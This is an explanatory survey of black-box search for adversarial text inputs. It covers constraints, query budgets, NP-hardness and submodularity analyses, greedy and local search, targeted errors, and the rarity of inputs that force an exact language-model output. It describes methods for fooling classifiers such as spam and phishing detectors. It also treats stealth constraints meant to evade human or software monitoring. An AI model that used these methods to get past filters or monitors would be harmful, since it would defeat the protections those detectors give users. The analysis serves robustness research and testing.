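# Black-box search for discrete adversarial inputs under targeting and stealth constraints

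## The attacker's problem: what can be changed, seen and counted

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Most research concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. A spam filter, for example, sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, and a spammer may reword a message until the filter lets it through. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls such cases evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained model but not the training data or the model.

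The alteration can be very small. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a sentiment classifier that rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99 per cent confidence. When "Spotless" replaced "Perfect", the classifier rated the phrase negative with 100 per cent confidence.

Words are discrete, so an attacker must pick one or another, with nothing in between. The same is true of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and of the categories in a table of data, such as a loan applicant's occupation. In an image, by contrast, an attacker can brighten a pixel by as little as they like, and can use the gradient to work out which pixels to alter. The gradient gives the output's response to a slight change in each input value. NIST names two main difficulties for attacks on text: the domain is discrete, and the altered text has to preserve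 the meaning of the original.

Limited access makes the attacker's problem harder. A black-box attacker can submit inputs and read outputs, but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) or its gradients. Anyone who uses a model through an ordinary web service is in this position, which is why NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical kind. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, and testers assume one when they want to examine the worst case. Early work on spam filters also assumed perfect knowledge, an assumption that Lowd and Meek rejected as unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). Their attacker had to learn about the filter by submitting messages and observing the verdicts. The attacker needed to find messages that still served the spammer and got through, using a reasonable number of queries (each an input and the answer it receives),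 but did not have to reconstruct the whole filter.

Real attackers often don't search systematically. NIST describes a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial samples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. The methodical attacker assumed in the research literature is more useful for testing than for describing everyday fraud.

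### The formal problem

Let x be the original input, y its correct class, and F the attacked model, which the attacker queries and tries to mislead. F initially classifies x correctly. The attacker may make certain changes to x, such as replacing a word with a synonym or swapping two neighbouring letters. Applying such changes gives a candidate x', a complete altered input that the search could submit to F.

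Constraints then rule some candidates out. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, write them as yes-or-no functions C_1 to C_m, each of which compares the candidate with the original. The feasible set contains the candidates that pass every one:

S(x) = {x' : every C_j(x, x') holds}

Here x' ranges over the inputs that the permitted changes can produce. Feasibility does not depend on the attacked model's output, so a feasible candidate may or may not mislead the model, and the attacker can usually check feasibility without querying the model.

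For images, one constraint is often enough. In the version used by Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, the altered image must lie within a distance R of the original, and a small enough R makes the change invisible. Text has no equivalent constraint because, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. Attacks on text therefore rely on several partial tests, such as checks of meaning or grammar. Many of these are stealth constraints, conditions meant to keep people or monitoring software from noticing the altered input or the series of queries.

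The goal function takes the model's output and returns whether the attack succeeded. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any error, F(x') ≠ y, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one output t chosen in advance, F(x') = t. Attacks outside classification can have other goals, such as changing every word of a translation system's output.

The attacker also has a query budget B, the largest number of queries allowed for one attack. The problem is then to find some x' in S(x) that meets the goal using at most B queries.

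Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, express all of this in one line for untargeted attacks on text. The model's label must change, the share of changed words must not exceed ρ, a measure of semantic similarity must reach at least τ, and the number of queries must not exceed B. Their experiments set ρ to 0.1, τ to 0.9 and B to 1,000. A ρ of 0.1 allows two changed words in a text of twenty. It allows none in a text of fewer than ten, so the feasible set contains only the original text. Under these settings, their method found a feasible candidate that met the goal for 41 to 64 per cent of attempted inputs, depending on the dataset, against a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen2.5. This share is called the attack success rate. They attempted only texts that the model had classified correctly, since a text it already gets wrong needs no attack.

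The formula F(x') ≠ y treats y as the correct answer for both the original and the altered text, an assumption Yoo and colleagues state explicitly. It can fail even when the meaning is preserved. In *Reevaluating*, Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves a passage's meaning but changes its correct label. A model that switched its answer would be right, but the goal function would still record a successful attack. Satisfying the formula therefore indicates a real error only to the extent that the constraints keep the correct answer fixed.

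### Four parts of an attack

The statement above separates elements that descriptions of attacks often combine. In *TextAttack*, which presents a software library of the same name, Morris and colleagues divide every attack on a language model into a goal function, a set of constraints, a transformation and a search method. The transformation, their name for the permitted changes, produces every variant it can, regardless of the goal or constraints. The constraints discard some of these variants, and the search method determines which of the rest to submit and what to try after the model responds.

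Many of the 16 published attacks rebuilt from such parts turned out to be similar. Two well-known ones, TextFooler and BAE, both pursue an untargeted goal and change words one at a time, in order of their apparent influence on the output. TextFooler takes its substitutes from a space of word vectors in which synonyms lie close together, while BAE uses a language model to predict which words would fit the gap. Their constraints also differ somewhat. Only one of the 16, DeepWordBug, comes with a goal function for targeted classification, so most of the evidence about search from this collection concerns the easier, untargeted goal.

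The division helps researchers compare search methods. According to Yoo and colleagues, researchers who propose a new search method often also alter the permitted changes or the constraints. A higher success rate may then come from a better search or merely from a larger feasible set, and researchers can tell which only by keeping the other parts fixed.

The limit on changes is not always independent of the query budget, however. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sets the maximum share of changed words according to how many queries remain. The limit equals a base value plus the remaining queries divided by the length of the text, up to a fixed maximum. For a twenty-word text, each remaining query adds five percentage points, so with a budget of 100 queries the limit stays at its maximum for most of the run and tightens only near the end. The feasible set therefore changes during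 the search, and a comparison of different query budgets would also vary the limit.

### What comes back from a query

Black-box attackers differ in how much information they get from each of the model's answers. Some get score feedback, which includes a probability or another graded number, while others get label-only feedback, which gives only the model's final decision. Research on text usually calls these the soft-label and hard-label settings, as *SEP-Attack* (2026) does, while NIST calls the corresponding attacks score-based and decision-based.

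An attacker may receive scores for all classes or, as *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) notes, for only some of them. The search needs to turn these scores into a measure of progress. For untargeted attacks, Yoo and colleagues use 1 − F_y(x'), where F_y is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, so the measure rises as that probability falls. Javeri and colleagues describe a measure common in attacks on images, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, which the attacker tries to close. For a targeted attack, the natural measure is the score of the chosen class. Under label-only feedback, none of these measures is available directly, because each query returns only the top-scoring class.

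In the most restrictive case, the attacker gets no answers from the attacked model. *Q-FAKER* (2025) studies this case. The attacker has one attempt and prepares one altered sentence for it using a surrogate model, which the attacker can evaluate freely and uses to predict how the attacked model will answer.

Query budgets vary widely, even for the same kind of task. For label-only attacks on text classifiers, Chen and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per text in *OASIS*, while Liang and colleagues allowed 100 in the main comparison in *PivotAttack*. A single search step may need several queries, as *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out, and the attack fails if the budget runs out before any candidate succeeds. Search methods also often return to candidates they have already tried, so the *TextAttack* library stores earlier results to avoid repeating queries. Morris and colleagues report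 that this alone made one attack run five times faster.

### A four-word example

The rest of this discussion uses a small example with invented numbers. The attacker may change four words in a text, a, b, c and d, either keeping each word (0) or replacing it with one particular synonym (1). That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 candidates, including the unchanged text.

The attacked model gives a score to each of three classes, and the class with the highest score wins. The scores are not probabilities and do not add up to one. The original class, which is the correct one, always scores 0.50. The target class, the one a targeted attacker wants, scores

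T = 0.10 + 0.15a + 0.10b + 0.05c − 0.05d + 0.45cd

and a third class scores

R = 0.10 + 0.25a + 0.20b.

The term 0.45cd is zero unless the attacker replaces both c and d. For instance, if the attacker replaces a, c and d and keeps b, T is 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.70 and R is 0.35, so the target class wins.

| a | b | c | d | Original class | Target class (T) | Third class (R) | Winner |
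|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Original |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Original |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Original |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Original |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Original |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | Third |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | Original |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | Original |
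| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Original |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Original |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.10 | Target |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Third |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.55 | Third |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 | Target |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.30 | Target |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.55 | Target |

The original class scores highest in nine rows, the target class in four and the third class in three. The attacker may replace each word with one synonym. There is no constraint yet, so the feasible set is the whole table, and any constraint added later will remove rows from it.

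Suppose the attacker first replaces a alone. With label-only feedback, the model returns "original", as it does for the unchanged text. An attacker who sees all three scores also learns that the third class has risen from 0.10 to 0.35 and that the gap between the two highest scores has narrowed from 0.40 to 0.15. But an attacker who receives only the score of the original class sees 0.50 in every row, so the measure 1 − F_y, with that score in place of F_y, would never change. An attacker with a budget of 16 queries could submit every row, so these differences would not matter, but the number of candidates doubles with each additional word that has a synonym.

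## Why discrete choices make the search hard

The four-word example has only 16 candidates because each word has a single synonym. In a text of W words with T substitutes each, every word can take T + 1 forms. Yoo and colleagues therefore count

(T + 1)^W − 1

altered texts, leaving out the unchanged original. With four words and one synonym each, that is 15. With 20 words and five substitutes each, it is 6^20 − 1, or about 3.7 × 10^15. An attacker who could submit a thousand of these every second would need more than 100,000 years to get through them.

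Limiting how many words an attacker may change greatly reduces the number of possible altered texts. With at most two of the 20 words changed, there are 100 single changes (20 × 5) and 4,750 double changes (190 pairs of words × 25), for a total of 4,850 altered texts. That is still nearly five times the 1,000 queries that Chen and colleagues allowed in *OASIS*. With up to five changed words, the total rises to about 52 million.

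The search is hard because substitutions interact, so the effect of one depends on which others the attacker has made. The large number of possible texts would not make it hard on its own. If each substitution added a fixed amount to the target class's score, whatever else the attacker changed, an attacker with score feedback could submit the original and each of the 100 single substitutions, then combine the best substitute for each word. This would find the best of all 3.7 × 10^15 texts after 101 queries.

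### What a gradient predicts

A text classifier first turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, and every calculation after that is continuous. A white-box attacker can therefore use the gradient to work out how the score would change if a word's embedding shifted slightly. But there is usually no word at the shifted position, and the nearest permitted substitute may be some distance away.

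To use the gradient anyway, the attacker has to extend it in a straight line from the original text's embedding v to the candidate's embedding v':

C(v') ≈ C(v) + ∇C(v) · (v' − v)

Here C is the score the attacker wants to raise and ∇C(v) is its gradient at the original text. For a smooth function, the error in this approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance between v and v'. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) show in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that the search becomes easy if the attacker relies on the approximation, because each substitution then adds a fixed amount to the estimated score. They also explain that the attacker shouldn't rely on it, because the embeddings of synonyms may not be close together and many networks contain ReLUs, units that output zero for any negative input and so put kinks in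 the function.

The four-word example shows how the guess fails. If a, b, c and d could take any value between 0 and 1, the gradient of T at the original text would be 0.15 for a, 0.10 for b, 0.05 for c and −0.05 for d. The term 0.45cd contributes nothing to the gradient because its slopes, 0.45d with respect to c and 0.45c with respect to d, are both zero there. If c and d both rise from 0 to 0.1, the gradient predicts no change in T, but T rises by 0.0045. If they both rise to 1, the gradient still predicts no change, but T rises by 0.45, so moving ten times as far makes the error a hundred times as large.

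With continuous inputs, an attacker could take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Once c had moved just over a ninth of the way, the slope for d would turn positive, and the attacker would see that the two changes interact. With words, the attacker can discover this interaction only by replacing c completely, which may use up one of very few permitted changes.

To measure how much this matters in practice, Lei and colleagues compared three attacks on a convolutional network, a classifier that looks for patterns in short runs of words. Each attack could replace up to 20 per cent of the words in a text. The first relied on the gradient's prediction alone. The second, a greedy method, tried substitutions on the model and kept the best one each time. The third, their own, used the gradient only to pick five words at a time, then tested combinations of substitutes for those words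 on the model.

| Method | Fake news | Spam | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient prediction alone | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Greedy, tested on the model | 28.4% | 24.9% | 45.0% |
| Gradient picks words, model tests substitutes | 45.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% |

The percentages are attack success rates. The gradient seems fairly good for identifying which words matter but poor for predicting what a particular substitute will do. On fake news, though, the gradient method took only about a seventh of the greedy method's time. The gap between the two lower rows may partly reflect random noise, because the network ran with 5 per cent dropout. Lei and colleagues think this noise put the greedy method at a disadvantage by obscuring the effect of changing one word.

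### Proofs that the problem is NP-hard

Lei and colleagues describe a candidate by a list of numbers l, with one entry per word. An entry of 0 keeps the word, and an entry of 1, 2 or more selects one of its substitutes. In their example, the list (0, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0, 0, 3) turns "like", "eat", "lunch" and "cafe" into "love", "have", "brunch" and "eatery", and leaves the other four words alone. If x_l is the text that l produces and C_t is the model's score for the target class t, the attacker's problem is to

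maximise C_t(x_l), with at most m entries of l different from 0.

They prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A method is quick if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Nobody knows whether a quick method for an NP-hard problem exists. This is the P versus NP question, which The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described as unsolved in late November.

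The proof starts from subset sum, a problem known to be as hard as any in NP. Given some whole numbers and a goal G, the problem is to decide whether any of the numbers add up to exactly G. Lei and colleagues turn this into an attack on a text. Each word's embedding contains one of the numbers, and each substitute's embedding contains zero, so keeping a word keeps its number in the total and replacing the word removes it. The model adds up the embeddings and gives a higher score the closer the total is to G, for example −(total − G)². The score reaches its maximum of zero exactly when the kept words solve the problem, so anyone who could always find the best attack quickly could also solve subset sum quickly. The published proof maximises the squared distance from G, but the argument needs to minimise it, so the minus sign here is a correction. The construction puts no limit on the number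 of changed words, which is equivalent to setting m to the length of the text.

A small example gives some idea of why such problems are hard. Suppose a text has four words worth 3, 7, 12 and 20, and replacing a word removes its value from the total. The total starts at 42, and the attacker wants 23. The best single change is to replace the word worth 20, which brings the total to 22. Any single change from there moves the total further from 23. Replacing another word gives 19, 15 or 10, and restoring the 20 gives 42. The only solution keeps the words worth 3 and 20 and replaces the other two, so the attacker's first change removed a word that the solution needs.

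The attacker in this construction knows exactly how the model works, so the hardness does not come from black-box access. A black-box attacker faces the same problem and must also learn about the model through queries.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, instead put the substitutes for all the words into one pool and let the attacker pick a set from it. For "I love this movie", the pool might contain "like" and "favor" as substitutes for "love", and "film" and "picture" as substitutes for "movie". The attacker may pick at most one substitute from each word's group. This is a partition matroid constraint, a rule that divides items into groups and limits how many may come from each. The number of permitted sets is the product of (1 + the size of the group) over all the words. When all the groups are the same size,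 this is one more than Yoo and colleagues' count, because it includes the original text.

Liu and colleagues infer NP-hardness from an older result about partition matroids in general, where the limit for each group can be any number. An attack on text is the special case with a limit of one. A special case of a hard problem can be easy, so the older result does not prove that the attack is NP-hard. The subset-sum construction does prove it, because it works with one substitute per word and so fits Liu and colleagues' version unchanged.

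### Diminishing returns and what greedy search can guarantee

NP-hardness rules out a quick method that always finds the best candidate, unless P equals NP. It leaves room for quick methods that always come reasonably close, provided the score behaves well. The property that researchers usually look for is submodularity, a form of diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the score that the attacker gets from a set of changes S. The function f is submodular if, for every set X contained in a larger set Y, and every change e outside Y,

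f(X ∪ {e}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {e}) − f(Y).

Adding e to the smaller set gains at least as much as adding it to the larger one. A function is monotone if adding a change never lowers its value.

Greedy search starts from no changes and repeatedly adds the change that raises f most. For functions with both properties, m steps of greedy search are guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best value that any m changes can achieve. *A Deterministic 0.401-Approximation for Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid Constraints* (2026) credits this result to Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher.

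Let O be the best set of m changes and S the set the search has built so far. Adding all of O to S would raise the value to at least f(O). Because returns diminish, the separate gains of the changes in O add up to at least their joint gain, so at least one of them closes at least 1/m of the gap between f(S) and f(O). The greedy choice does at least as well, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/m of the gap, and m steps leave at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the initial gap. This fraction is a quarter for two changes and rises towards 1/e, about 37 per cent, as m grows.

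In general, an efficient method can't guarantee an approximation ratio better than 1 − 1/e. According to *Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization* (2022), this ratio matches the limit that Nemhauser and Wolsey proved for problems with a cap on the number of elements.

However, the guarantee applies to the score, and an attacker needs that score to cross a threshold. With two classes, the target class wins when its probability exceeds 0.5. Reaching 63% of the best achievable probability is enough to win only if that best is above about 0.79. If the best candidate would reach 0.70, a greedy search could stop at 0.45 and fail while still meeting the guarantee.

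The ratio also depends on the constraint. Under a matroid constraint, the classical ratio for greedy search is 1/2, according to Buchbinder, Feldman and Garg (2018) in *Deterministic (1/2 + ε)-Approximation for Submodular Maximization over a Matroid*. Liu and colleagues incorrectly state that greedy search achieves 1 − 1/e under partition matroid constraints. Reaching that ratio takes a more elaborate method called continuous greedy. When there are two classes, the 1/2 guarantee alone never ensures that the target class wins, because half of a probability is never more than 0.5.

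Lei and colleagues avoid the matroid by defining f over positions in the text. Their f(S) is the best score the attacker can get by changing only the words in S, using any of the available substitutes. This makes f monotone, since the attacker can always leave an extra word unchanged. But computing f(S) requires a search over combinations of substitutes. With five positions in S and five substitutes for each, finding one value of f by brute force means checking 6^5 = 7,776 texts.

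They then set out to prove that f is submodular for two kinds of simplified network. One is a convolutional network without its dropout and softmax layers (the softmax turns raw scores into probabilities). Its windows, the short runs of words it examines, must not overlap, and its output weights must not be negative. The attacker may use only substitutes that do not lower the response of any pattern detector in the network. Returns diminish because the network keeps only the strongest response of each detector, so a second word that sets off the same detector adds little or nothing.

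The proof for this network is sound when each word has one substitute. With more, one step can fail because it equates the difference between two maxima with the maximum of the differences. Suppose a network has three detectors, worth 5, 5 and 4 points. The first word has two substitutes, one that sets off both five-point detectors and one that sets off the four-point detector. The second word's substitute sets off one of the five-point detectors, and the third word's substitute sets off the other. Changing the first word gives 10 points, and also changing either the second or the third adds nothing. Changing all three gives 14, because the attacker can now switch the first word to its other substitute. Changing the third word therefore adds 0 points when only the first has been changed, but 4 when the first two have. Returns still diminish if every substitute counts as a separate item, as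 in Liu and colleagues' version, so the guarantee of one half still holds.

The other network is recurrent, so it reads the text word by word and updates an internal state. Lei and colleagues require this state to be a single number, with positive weights and an activation function that never falls and that flattens as its input grows. Each word then enters the calculation as one number, so its best substitute is the same whatever the other words are, and the difficulty with several substitutes does not arise. These restrictions are severe. They exclude the ReLU, which does not flatten in this way, and the recurrent network that Lei and colleagues attacked in their experiments, which had 512 hidden units.

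### Interactions and local optima

Diminishing returns do not hold for larger language models. Liu and colleagues tested BERT, a language model often adapted for classification, after training it on IMDB film reviews. The original text was "I love this movie" and the target class was "negative". Replacing "love" with "get" raised the target's probability by 2.92 millionths. When "cinema" had already replaced "movie", the same change raised it by 4.77 millionths. The change had a larger effect when added to a larger set of replacements, which violates submodularity.

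These quantities are tiny, and none of the four texts came close to fooling the model. But the failure is common. Liu and colleagues checked 300 texts, 100 from each of three datasets, using a different model for each dataset. The objective was submodular for only one text. Because a single violation of any size disqualifies a text, the check shows that the guarantee almost never applies exactly, but not how far the scores depart from submodularity.

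*HydraText* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, gives a second BERT example, using a method that also tries to keep the altered text close to the original. The text is "arguably the year's silliest movie", and the paper reports that replacing "silliest" with "weirdest" gains 0.0024 when added to no other changes and 0.0281 when added to a larger set. The four scores printed beside the example give the opposite order. The score rises from 0.0041 to 0.0322 when "weirdest" is the only change, a gain of 0.0281, and from 0.0020 to 0.0044 when "probably" has already replaced "arguably", a gain of 0.0024, so on these figures returns diminish. The example does show that the score is not monotone, because "probably" by itself cuts it by about half.

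The four-word example has both features on a larger scale. Changing d alone lowers T from 0.10 to 0.05, but once c has changed, the same change raises T by 0.40, from 0.15 to 0.55. An attacker who tested each word separately would rank d last and probably discard it. Lei and colleagues' definition of f does not solve this problem. It lets the attacker leave d unchanged, so the loss of 0.05 becomes a gain of 0, but the gain after changing c is still 0.40.

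Now suppose the attacker may change at most two words and wants the target class to win. Greedy search first changes a, which brings T to 0.25, and then b, which brings it to 0.35. The third class now wins with 0.55, ahead of the original class with 0.50, so the model makes an error but not the one the attacker wants. (The scores in this example are not probabilities and need not add up to one.) From here the attacker can undo a change or exchange it for another:

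| Move from {a, b} | New set | T |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | {a, b} | 0.35 |
| Undo b | {a} | 0.25 |
| Undo a | {b} | 0.20 |
| Exchange b for c | {a, c} | 0.30 |
| Exchange b for d | {a, d} | 0.20 |
| Exchange a for c | {b, c} | 0.25 |
| Exchange a for d | {b, d} | 0.15 |

Every move lowers T, so {a, b} is a local optimum. The only success among the 11 texts with at most two changes is {c, d}, which gives 0.55. To reach it from {a, b}, the attacker has to make two exchanges, the first of which lowers the score. The greedy search closed 0.25 of the original gap of 0.45, or 56 per cent. If the changes had diminishing returns, two greedy steps would have closed at least 75 per cent.

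The greedy search fails partly because of the limit on changes. Without the limit, it would succeed by continuing from {a, b} to change c, which raises T to 0.40, and then d, which raises T to 0.80. A constraint can therefore rule out some successful candidates and also prevent the search from reaching those that remain.

Liu and colleagues use the submodularity index to measure how strongly changes reinforce one another. The index is the lowest value, over all the combinations under consideration, of the sum of the changes' separate gains minus their joint gain. For a submodular function, it is never negative. In the four-word example, c and d gain 0.05 and −0.05 separately and 0.45 together, so the index for pairs is −0.45. They prove a lower bound on the score at any local optimum, which holds whether or not f is submodular but weakens as the index falls.

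### Worst cases and typical cases

If P and NP differ, no quick method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem, but most real cases may still be easy. Subset sum, for example, is easy when the numbers are small, because a computer can keep a list of the totals it can reach. A thousand numbers below 100 have fewer than 100,000 possible totals, although the number of subsets has more than 300 digits. The hard cases need very large numbers, and there is no particular reason to expect an attack on a classifier trained on film reviews to resemble them.

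An attacker also rarely needs the best candidate, because any feasible text that crosses the threshold will do, and there may be many. In the *HydraText* experiments, Liu and colleagues ran TextFooler, a word-by-word attack, untargeted against BERT on IMDB reviews of 10 to 100 words. It succeeded on 99.25 per cent of them with an average of 221 queries, although the reviews had far too many variants to try them all.

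Longer texts have more candidates, yet they tend to be easier to attack. Liu and colleagues excluded very short texts from their experiments because there might be no successful candidate, and very long ones because almost any method would succeed. But length is not the only factor, since TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 79 per cent of single-sentence film reviews and only 58 per cent of news items, which are about twice as long on average.

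For one sentence from a film review, Liu and colleagues tried every combination of substitutes to find the best possible score. Their local search, which can add, undo or swap a substitution at each step, came close to that score. The lower bound they calculated for this sentence was about 0.5, nearly enough to ensure success. One sentence is weak evidence, and it had to have few enough combinations to try them all.

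A broader comparison suggests that simple greedy methods miss solutions on ordinary texts. Liu and colleagues took TextFooler's attack on BERT, kept its substitutes and constraints, and replaced its search with their own local search. On the single-sentence reviews, the success rate rose from 78.6 to 92.9 per cent, while the average number of queries rose from 128 to 614. The original search had therefore missed a feasible solution for at least 14 in every 100 of these reviews.

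## Requiring a particular error

Those film reviews were either positive or negative, so a classifier that got one wrong could only give it the opposite label. When a model has more than two possible outputs, causing a particular error is harder than causing any error.

Some attackers accept any error. Others need one class, as when someone wants a news classifier to file a business story under sport. If the attacked model writes text, the attacker may require an exact sequence of tokens. If it ranks pages for a search engine, the attacker may want a page to rise for certain user searches but not for others, perhaps because a page that turns up among unrelated results is more likely to attract attention. Each demand gives the attacker something different to maximise:

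| Demand | The attack succeeds if | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | F(x') ≠ y | 1 − F_y(x') |
| One chosen class | F(x') = t | F_t(x') |
| One exact sequence | the model returns z_1, z_2, …, z_T | the sum of the log-probabilities of z_1 to z_T |
| Chosen user searches only | the page rises for searches in A and stays put for those in B | the sum of its gains in A, minus λ times the sum of its movements in B |

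When the target is an exact sequence, each token's log-probability is calculated as if all the earlier target tokens were already in place. A high total log-probability does not guarantee that the model will produce the sequence. Suppose the attacker requires ten tokens, and the model gives nine of them a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.30, while a different token has a probability of 0.60 in that position. Sampling from these probabilities will produce the whole sequence about 27% of the time, but always choosing the most likely token will never produce it.

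For user searches, λ sets how much the attacker minds side effects. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, study nearly the opposite demand. Their attacker wants to hide a document from a search engine without knowing what users will type, so the change has to work for every search on the document's topic. The attacker therefore looks at the search that matches the altered document best and tries to make even that match poor:

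minimise over d' the maximum over X of sim(g(d'), g(X))

Here d' is the altered document, X is any text on its topic, g is a surrogate model that turns texts into embeddings, and sim measures how close two embeddings are.

One of their experiments suggests why it may be hard to affect some searches and spare others. They generated ten texts on each of 24 topics and compared the embeddings. For each of the 16 topics they list in detail, 85 to 100 per cent of the texts on other topics were at least as far from every text on the topic as its two least similar texts were from each other. If texts on one topic cluster like this, a change that moves a page's embedding closer to one search will probably move it closer to similar searches too. Searches on distant topics should be easier to spare.

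### When progress towards any error leads the wrong way

With two classes, 1 − F_y is the probability of the other class, so the objectives for any error and for a chosen class are identical. With more classes, probability lost by the correct class can go to any of the others. Suppose a classifier gives a business story 0.60 for business, 0.30 for world news and 0.10 for sport. One substitution changes these probabilities to 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05, and another to 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20. An attacker who wants any error picks the first substitution and succeeds. For an attacker who wants sport, that substitution is a step backwards, because it halves sport's probability and raises the leading class's probability from 0.60 to 0.65.

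The four-word example shows the same effect over several steps. An untargeted attacker who sees all three scores tries to close the gap between the original class and its nearest rival. Replacing a narrows this gap most, and then replacing b makes the third class win. Replacing c alone narrows the gap by only 0.05, and replacing d alone does not narrow it, so this attacker has little reason to try either. But c and d are the pair that makes the target class win. The target and third classes started level at 0.10, but after the changes to a and b the target trails by 0.20 and has to beat 0.55 instead of 0.50. If the limit is two changes, the attacker also has none left.

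Switching to the targeted objective is not always enough to avoid this, since greedy search on T also chose a and then b.

### How common the solutions are

Of the 16 candidates in the example, seven make the model err and four make it predict the target class. Of the ten that change one or two words, two make the model err and one makes it predict the target class.

Consider an attacker who simply submits candidates at random, with each draw independent of the others. If a share p of the candidates succeeds, the first success takes 1/p queries on average:

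| Candidates | Any error | Target class |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 7/16, or 2.3 queries | 4/16, or 4 queries |
| The 10 with one or two changes | 2/10, or 5 queries | 1/10, or 10 queries |

The share p, or density of solutions, affects how many queries a random search needs more than the number of candidates does. The 20-word text with five substitutes per word had about 3.7 × 10^15 altered versions. If 1 per cent of them succeeded, random draws would need 100 queries on average. Limiting the attacker to two changes left 4,850 versions, but if only one succeeded, random draws would need 4,850 queries on average. When p is small, an attacker who stops after the average number of queries, 1/p, still fails about 37 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of success takes about 3/p queries.

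A constraint makes random search harder only if it removes a larger share of the successful candidates than of the unsuccessful ones. A targeted goal also makes random search harder, because it reduces the number of successes without changing the feasible set. If errors were spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong classes, requiring a particular one would multiply the average number of random queries by K − 1.

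*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) measures the density of successful candidates around real texts. The experiment drew 5,000 random variants of each of 1,000 texts, replacing up to a quarter of the words with synonyms. For 90.66 per cent of IMDB film reviews, BERT still gave the correct label to more than nine in ten of the variants. Yet a search with the same limit on changes found a misleading variant for 89.9 per cent of the reviews it attacked. Successful candidates exist around most reviews but are usually a small minority. Their density is often unclear, because 5,000 draws cannot distinguish one in 100,000 from one in a billion. IMDB reviews have only two labels, so these densities apply to both targeted and untargeted attacks.

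The same experiments included an exhaustive search of every combination for small numbers of changes. On single-sentence reviews, replacing a single word could mislead BERT for 20 per cent of the texts. Allowing two changes raised this share to 40 per cent, three to 56.5 and four to 67.5. No search method could have succeeded within four changes on the remaining texts, about a third of the total, however many queries it made.

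### One exact output

A rough count shows how quickly solutions become rare when the attacker requires an exact sequence. Suppose that the model has a vocabulary of V tokens, that the attacker may put any token in each of L positions, and that the model must return T particular tokens. There are V^L possible inputs. If the model were a random mapping, one that assigned each input an output sequence at random, each input would have a chance of 1/V^T of giving the required sequence. The expected number of solutions would be

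V^L × V^(−T) = V^(L − T).

When the input and the required output have equal lengths, a random mapping has one solution on average, though about 37 per cent of such mappings would have none. Each extra input token multiplies both the number of solutions and the number of inputs by V, so the density of solutions stays at V^(−T) for T required tokens, whatever the input length. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, random draws would need 48,262 queries on average for one required token and about 2.3 billion for two.

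Restricting the input sharply reduces the number of solutions. Under a random mapping, about 33 of the 6^20 versions of the 20-word text would produce a required three-token sequence. For four tokens, the expected number is 0.0007, so there would almost certainly be no solution. Requiring the text to read fluently would lower the odds further.

Real models spread their outputs far less evenly than a random mapping would. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran three small language models with that vocabulary of 48,262 tokens on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal strings and runs of English words. A random mapping would output each token for about 2 × 10^(−5) of the inputs. For each model and kind of input, they picked 256 tokens whose shares lay between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5), which made them between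 two and 20,000 times rarer than under a random mapping. Other tokens were more common than under a random mapping, since the shares must add up to one.

Successive tokens also depend on each other. A model that has produced the first words of a familiar phrase is likely to finish it, so the phrase may be much easier to obtain than a probability of V^(−T) implies. A sequence of random tokens, which researchers use to develop some search algorithms, may be much harder to obtain. Models may also repeat words from their input, which the random mapping doesn't account for.

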